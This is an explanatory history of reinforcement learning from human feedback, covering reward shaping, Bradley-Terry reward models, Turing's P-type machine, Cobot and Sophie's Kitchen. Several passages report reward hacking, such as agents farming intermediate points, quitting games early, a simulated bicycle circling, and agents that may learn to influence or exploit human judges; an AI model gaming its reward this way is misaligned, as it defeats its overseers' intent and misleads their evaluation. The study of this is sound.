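# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: its history from interactive shaping to reward models

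## Reinforcement learning, shaping and the kinds of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an agent (a program or robot that acts) on people's judgments of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a scoring rule in advance, and the agent learns by trial and error to score well. In RLHF, people's judgments replace that rule, because nobody has written one or nobody trusts the one they have. The method became widely known through chat assistants such as ChatGPT, whose developers ask people which of several answers is best and train the assistant towards the kind of answer people choose. Training software by approval and disapproval is much older. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, count an experiment from 2001 among its early forms.

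### A robot in a corridor

A toy example can introduce the vocabulary. A corridor has three squares, numbered 1 to 3, and a charging dock beyond square 3. A robot starts on square 1 and can step left or right. It loses 1 point for every step except the step into the dock, which earns 10 points and ends the run. If it steps left from square 1, it hits the wall, loses a point and stays where it is.

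The square the robot stands on is the *state*, and its step left or right is the *action*. The number that follows each action, here −1 or 10, is the *reward*, and the rule that produces those numbers is the reward function. The robot's rule for picking an action in each state is its *policy*, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin".

What the agent tries to make large is the *return*, the sum of all future rewards. Most algorithms shrink later rewards with a *discount factor* between 0 and 1, written γ. With γ = 0.9, the robot that walks straight from square 1 to the dock gets a return of

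−1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9² × 10 = 6.2.

The *value* of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. For the robot that always goes right, the values of the three squares are 6.2, 8 and 10. Actions have values too. If this robot steps left from square 2 once and then goes right as usual, that step has a value of −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average in that state. For stepping left from square 2, the advantage is 4.58 − 8 = −3.42.

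An advantage depends on the policy. For the robot that always goes right, going right from square 2 has an advantage of exactly 0, because the robot would have done that anyway. For a robot that goes right on squares 1 and 3 but tosses a coin on square 2, the value of square 2 is only about 5.1, and the same step right has an advantage of about 2.9. People's praise may work in the same way, since a teacher praises a beginner for something that would go unmentioned in an expert.

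If γ is 0, the agent is *myopic* and considers only the next reward. A myopic robot on square 1 or 2 has no reason to go right, since it loses a point with either step. The dock affects its choice only on square 3. The problem of linking a late reward to the early steps that led to it is called *credit assignment*, and many reinforcement learning methods exist to solve it.

### Why ask people at all

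The rules of the corridor fit into a few sentences. Nobody can write such short rules for a household robot or a car in city traffic, two examples that Kaufmann and colleagues give. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) state in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that in many real problems, writing down a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem. Judging is often much easier. A person who could not list the rules of a tidy kitchen can still see whether a kitchen is tidy.

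A slightly wrong reward function can also do more harm than expected, because an agent that optimises hard will find ways to score well without doing what was intended. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that kept collecting intermediate points without ever finishing the task, and agents that left a game early to avoid losing points. People who watch the agent can object to such behaviour as it happens. Their feedback does not fully solve the problem, however, and the survey acknowledges that how much it helps is disputed, since an agent trained on human judgments may learn to influence the judge or exploit the judge's mistakes.

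Learning speed is a more practical reason. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) points out that agents that start from nothing often need between hundreds and hundreds of thousands of attempts. A robotic car cannot attempt a mountain road a thousand times. Faster processors do not help much, because a robot that acts ten times a second takes the same time to gather ten thousand samples whatever its processor. A person who already knows something about the task might spare the robot most of those samples.

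### Two meanings of shaping

The early literature on this subject uses the word "shaping" in two senses, and readers who confuse them will misread much of it.

The older sense of "shaping" comes from animal training. In 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two graduate students taught a pigeon to bowl by swatting a wooden ball with its beak. According to Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, this was the first time Skinner had trained an animal by hand, whereas in his earlier experiments the apparatus had delivered the food. He first used the term in print in 1951, in an article that explained how to teach a dog to raise its head. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall and rewards the dog whenever its head rises above it. Once the dog does this often, the trainer picks a slightly higher line and repeats the process. A magazine writer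 who doubted this brought Skinner a Dalmatian, and within twenty minutes the dog was running up a wall.

Shaping, in Skinner's sense, means rewarding successive approximations to a behaviour that the learner does not yet show. The trainer gradually raises the standard. When an animal is being trained to raise its head, for example, a height that earned food in the first minute no longer does by the tenth. Knox and colleagues use the word in this sense to describe training in which a person watches an agent act and sends it positive or negative signals, which is usually called *interactive shaping*.

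In the other, more technical sense of shaping, the task already has a reward function, and the designer adds a bonus to speed up learning. In the corridor, the designer might give the robot a small reward for each step to the right, so that it can start learning before it first reaches the dock by chance. But the agent may learn to collect the bonus instead of doing the task. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm saw this in 1998 when they trained a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards a goal and did not punish it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

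Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses are safe. The answer of Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, starts from a *potential*, a number Φ(s) that the designer attaches to each state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it gets the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on their paper, illustrates the effect with a simplified bicycle. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Adding a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal makes a forward move worth 2 and leaves a backward move at −1. A rider who goes forward and back gains 1 point per round trip, and repeating this forever earns more than any finite reward at the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises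 by 3 with each position towards the goal, a forward move still earns the extra 3, but a backward move loses 3. The round trip then totals −2, the same as without any bonus.

A policy is optimal with the bonus exactly when it is optimal without it. This guarantee holds because the bonus lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the order of the actions does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, may produce a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

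The best potential is the value of each state under the optimal policy. In the corridor, those values are 6.2, 8 and 10 for the squares and 0 for the dock. Every step right then scores 0 in total, reward and bonus together, and a step left from square 2 scores −3.42, which is its advantage. Even a robot that considered only the next step's score would walk straight to the dock, because that score already includes the step's long-run consequences. A designer who knew these values would not need to train the robot, so in practice the designer estimates them. For a robot on a grid whose moves succeed four times out of five, Klassen's lecture uses minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

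A human trainer may provide this kind of signal. Knox and colleagues conjecture that people judge an action by what they expect it to lead to, as when a teacher frowns at a checkers move that loses no piece now but will lose the game. They had not tested this, but if it is true, the person has already done most of the credit assignment.

The theorem does not easily carry over to human trainers. It requires a fixed potential, as Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, and a trainer who raises the line on the wall does not have one. It also assumes an existing reward function, whose optimum it preserves. Bahrpeyma distinguishes adding to a reward from replacing it, and in most work on human feedback the person's judgments replace it. That leaves no original objective for the theorem to preserve, and if the judgments are wrong,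 the agent learns the wrong thing.

### Four ways to teach an agent

Pressing a button is one way for a person to convey what they want, and the alternatives make quite different demands.

| Kind of feedback | What the person does | What the agent gets | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reward | Watches, and gives a positive or negative number | How good this behaviour was, on the person's own scale | "+1" after a step right |
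| Preference | Looks at two behaviours and picks the better one | Which is better, but not by how much | "The run of 3 steps beats the run of 7" |
| Demonstration | Performs the task, often by steering the agent | What to do in the states that the person passed through | The person drives the robot to the dock |
| Advice | States what to do under some condition | The right action wherever the condition holds | "On square 2, go right" |

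Demonstrations provide the most detail per minute but require the most skill from the teacher. In 1989, a neural network called ALVINN learned to map camera images to steering wheel positions while a person drove a car. This works for driving because many people can drive, but few can fly a helicopter, and hardly anyone can control every joint of a robot at once. Knox and colleagues use the phrase "everyone's a critic" to argue for evaluation, since people can often judge behavior they can't demonstrate.

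Even good demonstrations have limits. The agent can copy them directly or try to infer the reward function behind them, an approach called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Kaufmann and colleagues note that several reward functions will usually explain the same demonstrations equally well, and that the agent has trouble becoming better than its teacher. Perhaps their most telling objection is that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, people may want a self-driving car to drive more cautiously than they do.

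One sentence of advice can cover many states, but the agent has to understand it. In 2009, that required either advice written in a programming language, which excluded most teachers, or a lot of hand-labelled text for each task. Language models have since removed much of this obstacle, so advice looks more attractive now.

Human reward and preferences are both *evaluative feedback*, meaning that the person judges behaviour the agent has produced and need not know how to produce it. Reward is quicker to give, because the person can react while watching. But the numbers are hard to interpret, because one trainer's +1 may be another's +3, and the same trainer may grow stricter or get bored. A preference needs no scale, but the person has to look at two behaviours to provide one small fact about them. Metz and colleagues consider pairwise comparisons a very limited form of communication and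 would like systems to accept much more. They also report that comparisons have become so common that many people use "RLHF" to mean only learning from comparisons.

### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

An agent may need ratings for millions of actions, and people are too slow to provide them. The standard solution is a *reward model*, a function learned from human judgments that predicts how a person would rate a behaviour. People judge a sample of behaviours, the model generalises from it, and the agent trains against the model's predictions. Kaufmann and colleagues describe other advantages. Fitting a reward model is an ordinary prediction problem, engineers can test the model separately from the agent, and the agent can keep practising on episodes that nobody has rated.

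If the judgments are numbers, the model can learn to predict the numbers. If they are preferences, something has to connect "A is better than B" to a score for A and a score for B, and for this the field uses a formula from the statistics of taste tests. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. In its modern form, if A has the score r(A) and B has the score r(B), then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

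Two options with equal scores each have a probability of 0.5 of being chosen. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring option has a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, and if they differ by 2, about 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The statistician fits the scores by looking for those that make the observed choices most probable.

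The idea of inferring a hidden scale from comparisons is older than Bradley and Terry's model. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a specimen of handwriting. He supposed that each specimen causes a reaction in the observer that varies from one occasion to the next, and that the observer reports which reaction was stronger. If the reactions follow a normal curve, the chance of preferring one specimen to another depends on the distance between their average reactions. Bradley and Terry's model uses a logistic curve instead, and in practice the two models give nearly the same answers. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley credits the logistic model to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it for chess players in 1929, and remarks that various authors have discovered and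 rediscovered it.

Bradley works through a taste test with 372 judgments of four variations of one product. The second variation beat the first in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%, and the fitted model gives 83%. Nobody compared the third variation with the fourth, but the model can still predict the result, about 62% in favour of the third, because both were compared with the first and the second. A modern reward model replaces the list of four scores with a neural network that computes a score from the content of the behaviour, so it can score things that no one has ever compared with anything.

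All this assumes that a single scale lies behind the choices. Bradley found that food and consumer data usually fit well, but he also retells an example from the 1952 paper in which two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets. One judge put the first diet last, choosing it once in ten comparisons, and the other put it first, choosing it seven times in ten. When Bradley pooled their answers, the second diet came out on top, though the first judge had it level with the third diet and the other had it second. A reward model trained on the pooled choices of many people has the same problem.

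### Three questions

Methods for learning from people differ in what the person signals, how the algorithm interprets that signal, and how it turns the signal into behaviour.

The question of what feedback means is the easiest to overlook, because the person can give the same feedback whatever the answer. Suppose someone presses "good" when the robot steps right from square 2. The algorithm can treat the press as an ordinary reward to add up over time. It can also treat it as an estimate of the step's long-run value, which in the corridor is 8, or as an advantage, which is 0 for a robot that always goes right and 2.9 for one that tosses a coin there. The robot's behavior depends on which interpretation the algorithm uses. A robot that adds up the presses may learn to step back to square 1, for which the trainer gives no feedback, and then step right again to earn more praise, much like the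 bicycle riding in circles.

The simplest way to turn the signal into behaviour is to predict how much the person will approve of each available action and take the one with the highest prediction, without looking further ahead. Knox and colleagues built their TAMER system this way. A second method runs full reinforcement learning on the predicted approval, planning over many steps. A third skips the prediction and adjusts the policy directly, making an action more likely when people approve of it and less likely when they do not.

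## From Turing's pleasure and pain machine to Cobot

Alan Turing tried to teach a machine by reward and punishment in 1948, before he had a computer to run it on. He worked through its steps with pencil and paper and described the attempt in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for the National Physical Laboratory in London. His "P-type" machine had one input for "pleasure" and another for "pain". It started with most of its instructions missing, and the trainer had to fill the gaps by sending these two signals.

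### How pleasure and pain worked

Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, give a simplified example with five states. In each state the machine performs a fixed action, A or B, and then moves to another state. The next state depends on a setting of 0 or 1, which can be definite, tentative or still missing.

| State | Action | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | missing |
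| 2 | B | 0, definite |
| 3 | B | 1, tentative |
| 4 | A | missing |
| 5 | B | 1, definite |

The machine finds its next state by doubling the number of the current one, adding the setting, dividing by 5 and keeping the remainder. From state 2, it does B and moves to state 4. There it does A, finds no setting, picks one at random and marks it as tentative. If it picks 0, it moves to state 3, because twice 4 is 8, which leaves a remainder of 3. In state 3 it does B and returns to state 2. It then repeats B, A, B until the trainer steps in.

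Pleasure makes all tentative settings definite, and pain erases them. A trainer who likes the sequence B, A, B can send pleasure, and the machine will then repeat the sequence forever, because pain has no effect on definite settings. If the machine had picked 1 in state 4, it would have stayed there and done nothing but A. Pain would have erased that setting, but also the tentative one in state 3, which had played no part in the mistake. The trainer cannot indicate which setting is at fault, so the P-type machine has a severe credit assignment problem.

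Turing trained one such machine, with a tape added as memory, until it could carry out any computation. Copeland and Proudfoot note that his method demanded considerable intelligence from the trainer, and that he called it "perhaps a little disappointing" because it was too unlike the way people teach a child. Two years later, in the paper that proposed the Turing test, he wrote only that he had taught a "child-machine" a few things. Copeland and Proudfoot trace the later success of training algorithms to numerical weights, which a program can adjust a little at a time. The P-type machine allowed only all-or-nothing changes.

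Decades later, Rouly's *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines* described software and hardware versions of Turing's machine. In one experiment, 255 simulated mice had to find food by smell, and relief from hunger replaced a trainer's pleasure signal. Most failed to learn how to survive, but three learned to stay beside the food and lived so long that Rouly had to end the run.

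### Robots and the clicker

Other researchers borrowed from animal trainers. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a mobile robot that started with a few built-in behaviours. Well-timed rewards gradually shaped these behaviours, in Skinner's sense of the word, until the robot could perform several different tasks.

In clicker training, a dog trainer first teaches the animal that a click means food is coming, then uses the click to mark the exact moment when the animal does something right. The European patent *autonomous robot* (2006), first filed in April 2001, applies this to robots. To teach a robot to dig, the trainer breaks the behaviour into smaller steps, "sit", "hello" and "dig", and guides the robot along them with repeated clicks. The main reward comes only when the robot performs the whole behaviour.

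Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002), in *Robotic clicker training*, tried the method on an enhanced version of AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot. In the abstract, they call it promising for teaching unusual behaviours and sequences of actions, but give no figure for how quickly or reliably the robot learned. In the same year, Blumberg and colleagues described a simulated dog in *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters*, which cites the earlier robot work. Both papers came too late to influence Cobot, whose designers had collected five months of feedback by October 2000.

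### An agent in the Living Room

Cobot was a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world that Pavel Curtis founded in 1990 at Xerox PARC, a research centre in California. People moved between the rooms of a virtual mansion, talked to whoever was there, and typed commands called *verbs* to act or express a feeling. If someone typed "comfort buster", everyone in the room read that this person comforted Buster. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe how their program logged in like any other user and stayed in the Living Room, which usually held five to twenty people.

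When Cobot joined LambdaMOO in 1999, it only responded to others. It soon began to count who did what to whom, and users could ask it who their closest companions were or who behaved like them. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that interactions with Cobot rose from 3 to more than 50 in every 1,000 events when this service opened. Users competed for a higher place on its list of favourite playmates. Few experimental agents have had so many potential trainers, but these users had all come to LambdaMOO for other reasons and could lose interest at any time.

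In May 2000, the researchers let Cobot act on its own initiative. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions:

- It could stay silent.
- It could start a topic in four ways, by proposing sports, proposing politics, or repeating a sentence from the sports or politics pages of the *Boston Globe*.
- It could start a "roll call" in two ways, with a noun or a verb phrase from recent conversation.
- It could comment on the state of the room, for example "It sure is quiet".
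- It could introduce two people whom it had never seen interact.

Roll calls were a popular game in LambdaMOO. Someone tired of hearing about Monica Lewinsky might announce a roll call for everyone who felt the same, and those who did would join in.

If Cobot had spoken more often, it would have gathered feedback faster but also irritated people. Before the public launch, Isbell and colleagues therefore worked with a few friendly users in a private room to tune how often it spoke. They also gave users a verb that stopped Cobot from speaking aloud for a while.

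### What a hug was worth

Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" to send Cobot a positive or negative number. The researchers also counted some of the verbs, such as "hug" and "spank", that users had typed to show approval or disapproval of Cobot's replies long before it could learn from them. These implicit signals counted for less than the explicit ones, since a hug might be a greeting or a joke. If somebody sent several signals about the same action, Cobot's program added them up.

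The program credited each signal to the last action Cobot had chosen on its own initiative, then passed some of the credit back to earlier actions, as standard reinforcement learning does. It thus treated praise as an ordinary reward to accumulate over time.

This caused mistakes, because Cobot also kept answering people as before. A user might hug it for a witty reply, and the program would credit the hug to a sentence about baseball from two minutes earlier. Some users knew which of Cobot's remarks were part of the learning experiment, but Cobot never identified them. Isbell and colleagues accepted the misattributed feedback as noise.

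### A separate policy for each person

Cobot learned a separate policy for each LambdaMOO user, rather than one for the community as a whole, and chose its actions from a mixture of the policies of the users present.

Each policy was linear. The program described the situation by a list of numbers, or *features*, and gave each feature nine weights, one for each action. When a feature was present, a positive weight made the action more likely and a negative weight made it less likely. The features included how active the user was, how many of the user's regular companions were in the room, which groups of verbs the user had used recently, and whether anyone had just held a roll call. Another feature was always 1, so its weights captured what the user liked in any situation. All weights started at 0, so each action began with probability 1/9.

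Isbell and colleagues considered learning a single function from everybody's feedback, and gave three reasons against it.

Cobot's designers thought that who was in the room mattered more than anything else about the situation, and they built that assumption in by using separate policies. A single learner trained on pooled feedback could have received the same information as extra features, but it would have had to learn from that feedback how much they mattered.

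Data was also scarce, with fewer than 700 feedback events a month. Any combination of about 250 people might be present, so a learner that represented all of them would have faced an enormous number of possible situations. Cobot had to learn quickly, because users would stop training it if they saw no effect.

The designers' last reason was that a few enthusiasts would probably provide much of the feedback, and these people should not decide how Cobot treated everyone else. If one user rewards roll calls 500 times and fifty others each punish them 3 times, the pooled total is 350 in favour, so an agent that maximises it will hold roll calls even when the enthusiast is away. With separate policies, the enthusiast's 500 rewards can at most raise the probability of roll calls to 1 in that user's own policy. Mixing policies also avoids having to decide whether one person's "reward" means as much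 as another's.

The drawback was that Cobot could not use what it learned from one person to please another. For each newcomer, it started with nine equally likely actions, even if many people with similar tastes had already trained it. Pooling makes the most of scattered feedback, but it can produce a compromise that suits few of the people who gave the feedback, as Bradley's example of the two pork tasters showed.

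Mixing policies also left open how much weight to give each person's preferences. Isbell and colleagues refer to a separate paper by Christian Shelton for the exact rule. If it were a plain average, one person who wanted only roll calls, grouped with nine others who had no preferences, would raise the share of roll calls only from 22% to about 30%. That would protect the others, but the person who wanted roll calls might see little result from their training.

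### Five months of training

The learning version of Cobot ran from 10 May to 10 October 2000. It chose 63,123 actions, about one every three and a half minutes. A total of 254 users gave feedback on 3,171 of them, or about one in twenty.

Users gave very uneven amounts of feedback. Of the 254, 218 gave 20 events or fewer, and 15 gave 50 or more. One person, whom the paper calls User M, provided 594 events, almost a fifth of the total; the designers had expected such a user. Anyone who trains a system on ordinary users' ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, likewise depends on whoever chooses to respond.

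User M loved roll calls, and Cobot learned a policy for M that chose them with a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.22 if it had picked actions at random. The paper reports an entropy of 0.03 for this policy. Entropy measures how widely the choices are spread, and it would be 2.2 if all nine actions were equally likely. For it to be as low as 0.03, nearly all the probability must have fallen on one of the two kinds of roll call. User S, with 69 events, preferred comments on the state of the room. Cobot's policy for S chose these with a probability of 0.38 and had an entropy of 1.93.

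For most other users, the policies stayed close to uniform, which is unsurprising because 20 events spread over nine actions amount to about two per action. Some of these people may have had no firm preferences, and others may have had preferences that Cobot had too little feedback to detect, but the two cases cannot be distinguished from the data.

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) compares three rankings of Cobot's nine actions to check that it had learned from its keenest trainers. The first ranked the actions by the average rewards User M gave, the second by the policy learned for M, and the third by how much more often Cobot took each action when M was present. The rankings agreed almost perfectly, and the results for User S were similar. Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly when M came in and became more uniform after M left, either because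 M often visited when few others were around or because the rule for mixing policies gave more weight to people with clear preferences.

This is good evidence that the algorithm turned feedback into matching behaviour, but much weaker evidence that people enjoyed the result. The study had no control group, such as a second Cobot that chose actions at random or ignored its feedback, so nobody can tell whether learning made people enjoy Cobot more. Isbell and colleagues also considered it virtually impossible to replicate the experiment in a worldwide community whose members come and go and whose customs change.

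A few policies also depended on the situation. User O disliked roll calls most when there had already been several or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. User C's preferences changed when everyone in the room was making roll calls. User P followed Cobot to its own room in the mansion, where it was usually alone, and trained it to behave differently there than in the Living Room. The researchers found these cases by comparing each feature's weights with those of the feature that was always 1. If the two sets pointed in clearly different directions, the feature had changed what the user wanted. The evidence is stronger for O than for C and P, whose weights were all small.

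### Why the average reward fell

Researchers usually judge a reinforcement learning agent by whether its average reward goes up. Cobot's average reward went down over the five months, even for Users M and S, whose preferences it had learned well. Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward was the wrong measure, and gave two explanations.

One difficulty was that people's tastes changed. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and the researchers had seen them enjoy other objects there at first and later find them annoying. Users who hugged Cobot for a joke might spank it for the same joke a few months later. The reward function therefore changed over time, whereas most reinforcement learning theory assumes that it is fixed. Cobot's features for recent roll calls could capture some short-term boredom, as they did for User O, but it had no feature for whether a user had tired of roll calls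 after three months.

The other explanation was that once Cobot behaved as users wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. A programmed reward function, by contrast, keeps giving rewards after the agent has learned the desired behavior. If User M rewards ten of the first twenty roll calls and only one of the next twenty, the average reward per roll call drops from 0.5 to 0.05, though M may like the later ones just as much.

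The reward curves support part of this account. The researchers plotted the sum of rewards and punishments and the total amount of feedback regardless of sign, and both fell. If users had simply become angry, punishments would have replaced rewards, and the total amount of feedback would have held steady or risen. According to a caption in the 2000 paper, the graph counts only actions that received feedback, but its axis runs to about 60,000 steps and Cobot received only 3,171 feedback events. The curves must therefore also include actions that received no feedback, which count as 0 and lower the average.

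The graph does not show why people stopped giving feedback. User M may have been content, or bored with roll calls or with training a chat program. M may also have visited less often. Isbell and colleagues favour contentment because Cobot's policies for M and S matched the feedback these users had given. But that feedback came largely from earlier months, so it cannot prove that they were still pleased at the end. A policy that chooses roll calls 99% of the time also gives its user few chances to reward anything else, which makes a change of taste harder to notice. The researchers could have asked M and S, but they report no interviews.

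A reward of 0 had become ambiguous. It might come from someone who was delighted, someone who disliked the action but did not bother to punish it, or someone who was not reading the screen. Cobot's algorithm treated all three alike. If contentment was the main cause of these zeros, then people's feedback behaved less like a reward than like an advantage, which shrinks to 0 once the agent reliably does the right thing. The COACH algorithm was later based on that interpretation.

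## Sophie's Kitchen: how people use a reward button

Cobot's designers had to guess what their users meant by a hug, a punishment or silence. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, two roboticists at the MIT Media Lab, invited people to train a simulated robot, logged every reward, and then asked the players what they had been trying to do. Earlier trainable agents, including Cobot and the clicker-trained AIBO, had treated human reward like any other reward from the environment. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested whether people actually give reward that way.

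### Learning to bake a cake

The robot, Sophie, stands in a small kitchen between a shelf, a table and an oven. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray start on the shelf. Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object, and can hold only one thing at a time. To bake a cake, it has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) lists a way to do this in 28 actions.

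The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states. Sophie loses 0.04 points for each ordinary step, to encourage short solutions. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, subtract a whole point and send Sophie back to the start. The player watches and can drag the mouse up or down at any time to send a reward between −1 and 1.

Sophie learned by *Q-learning*, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. This number estimates the return from taking the action and then choosing the best actions from there on. When an action leads from state s to state s′ and brings a reward r, the algorithm updates its estimate:

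new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

"max Q(s′, a′)" is the value of the best action in the new state. The part in square brackets is the new estimate of the step's worth minus the old one. The *learning rate* α, here 0.3, determines how much of that difference the algorithm adds. The discount factor γ was 0.75.

Suppose Sophie tips flour into the bowl, an action with a current value of 0.16. The player sends a reward of 0.5, and there is a penalty of 0.04 for the step, so r is 0.46. If the best action in the new state has a value of 0.4, the step now seems to be worth 0.46 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.76. That is 0.6 more than the old estimate, so the new value is 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.34.

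A discount factor of 0.75 is low for such a long task. A point earned for the finished cake, 27 steps after the first action, would add about 0.0004 to the value of that first action. Sophie therefore depended heavily on the rewards players gave along the way.

### Rewards for an empty bowl

Eighteen people came to the laboratory to train Sophie. They played for as long as they thought necessary, and then the experimenter tested how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone. Players received between $5 and $10 depending on the result. On average they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7, so they were not all novices.

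The researchers told the players that they could only send Sophie feedback, not instructions. A player could click on an object while sending a reward to show that the reward was about that object. The learning algorithm ignored the click and applied the reward to Sophie's last action as usual. The researchers recorded the clicks solely to study what people were trying to say.

If players had used these object rewards as feedback, they would mostly have clicked on the object Sophie had just handled. For eight of the 18 players, fewer than half of the object rewards went to that object. In the interviews, many players said they had been pointing at the object they wanted Sophie to use next.

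To count such cases, the researchers looked for a reward that could not be feedback. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2005), an early manuscript with the same title as the thesis, explains why they chose the bowl and the tray. Some players taught Sophie to put ingredients away after use, so a reward for flour on the shelf might be praise for tidying up. But no sensible recipe includes putting an empty bowl or tray back on the shelf, so a player who rewards either object while Sophie faces the shelf must mean "pick this up". Fifteen of the 18 players gave at least one such reward.

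Thomaz and Breazeal called these *anticipatory rewards* because they concern an action that the agent has not taken yet. There is good evidence that people give them, but it doesn't show how common they are. One such reward was enough to count a player among the 15, and clicking on an object may have encouraged people to point at things. The researchers had no comparable test for ordinary rewards, which were not tied to an object.

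### How a hint becomes a wrong lesson

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm cannot represent a reward for a future action. Suppose all of Sophie's values are 0 and it picks up the eggs. The player does nothing, and the penalty for the step lowers the value of that action to −0.012. Sophie then puts the eggs back. The player, who wants Sophie to start with the bowl, clicks on the bowl and sends a reward of 1.

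The algorithm credits this reward to the last action, which was putting the eggs back. The value of that action rises to 0.3 × (1 − 0.04) = 0.288. The value of picking up the bowl stays at 0.

The error then spreads to the action before it. If Sophie picks up the eggs again, it reaches a state where an action worth 0.288 is available. Even if the player sends no reward, the value of picking up the eggs rises from −0.012 to about 0.044, which is more than the value of picking up the bowl. Sophie has started to learn to pick up the eggs and put them back, although the player asked for the bowl.

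Later feedback can correct such mistakes. All but one of the 18 players eventually taught Sophie to bake the cake, although a software error interrupted four of them on the first day. It is harder to tell how much the misread hints slowed training, because the researchers had no comparison group whose hints Sophie understood.

### A separate channel for guidance

To address this, Thomaz and Breazeal gave players a second button. Right-clicking an object drew a yellow square around it, which meant "pay attention to this". Sophie now waited 1.5 seconds before each action. If a guidance message arrived, it chose at random among the available actions that involved the object. Otherwise it chose as before, among the actions with the highest values. The left button still sent rewards, which the algorithm used to update the values.

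Guidance can come close to a direct command. When Sophie faces the full shelf with empty hands, it can pick up any of the five objects or turn in either direction, so it has seven options. A yellow square around the bowl leaves only one, picking up the bowl. But players could not guide turns, because a turn involves no object, and turns make up ten of the 28 actions in Thomaz's example.

Thomaz first tried this herself, in ten training sessions with guidance and ten without, on a slightly easier version of the task without the spoon. She rewarded or punished every action in both conditions. With guidance, Sophie needed 93 actions on average instead of 152. These sessions suggest that steering the agent helps even when the trainer never misuses the reward button, though Thomaz knew what she hoped to find.

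The researchers then compared 11 players who had the guidance button with 17 who could send only feedback. The table gives the averages for each group.

| Measure | Feedback only | Feedback and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions needed | 816 | 368 |
| Attempts that ended in failure | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Failures before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 |
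| Different states visited | 124 | 63 |

Guidance roughly halved the training time. Sophie also visited half as many states, which matters because reinforcement learning often struggles when there are too many states to explore. Thomaz describes the guided training as more successful because it involved fewer failures, and considers this especially valuable for a physical robot that might break. But attempts fell more steeply than failures, so the share of attempts that failed rose from about two in three to about four in five. A robot with a guidance button would break less often in total only because its training would end sooner.

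It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the button, because the groups were small and the researchers recruited them separately instead of assigning players at random. The guided version also had no object rewards, and its pause gave players extra time to think before each action. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, though the statistical tests were one-tailed, which makes it easier for a result in the expected direction to count as significant. Guidance may not help as much outside this one toy kitchen. In a task with hundreds of objects, a player might not know which one to click on, or clicking on it might not make clear what to do with it.

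The study also cannot separate two possible benefits of guidance. Guidance steers the agent towards useful actions, and it gives people another way to give hints, so they use rewards for hints less often. Thomaz's own sessions are evidence for the first benefit. To measure the second, the researchers could have added a guidance button that had no effect on Sophie and checked whether the rewards became more accurate.

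A later system kept a single feedback channel but changed how the algorithm interpreted it. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (2012) describes a version of TAMER, tested on the humanoid robot Nexi, that accepts feedback on what the robot intends to do as well as on what it has done. A person can then object when the robot signals a dangerous action, so the robot can learn to avoid the action without taking it first.

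### More praise than punishment

Players in the first study also gave more praise than punishment, and on average 69.8% of their rewards were positive. Most players already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. This counted against Thomaz and colleagues' initial suspicion that players gave more praise only because Sophie was improving.

One possible reason is that people wanted to encourage Sophie. Some told interviewers they thought it would learn better from praise. If people gave rewards as encouragement, some of those rewards were unrelated to the action they followed. When most rewards are positive, an agent that maximizes their total can also learn to prolong a task instead of finishing it, a problem that TAMER later addressed.

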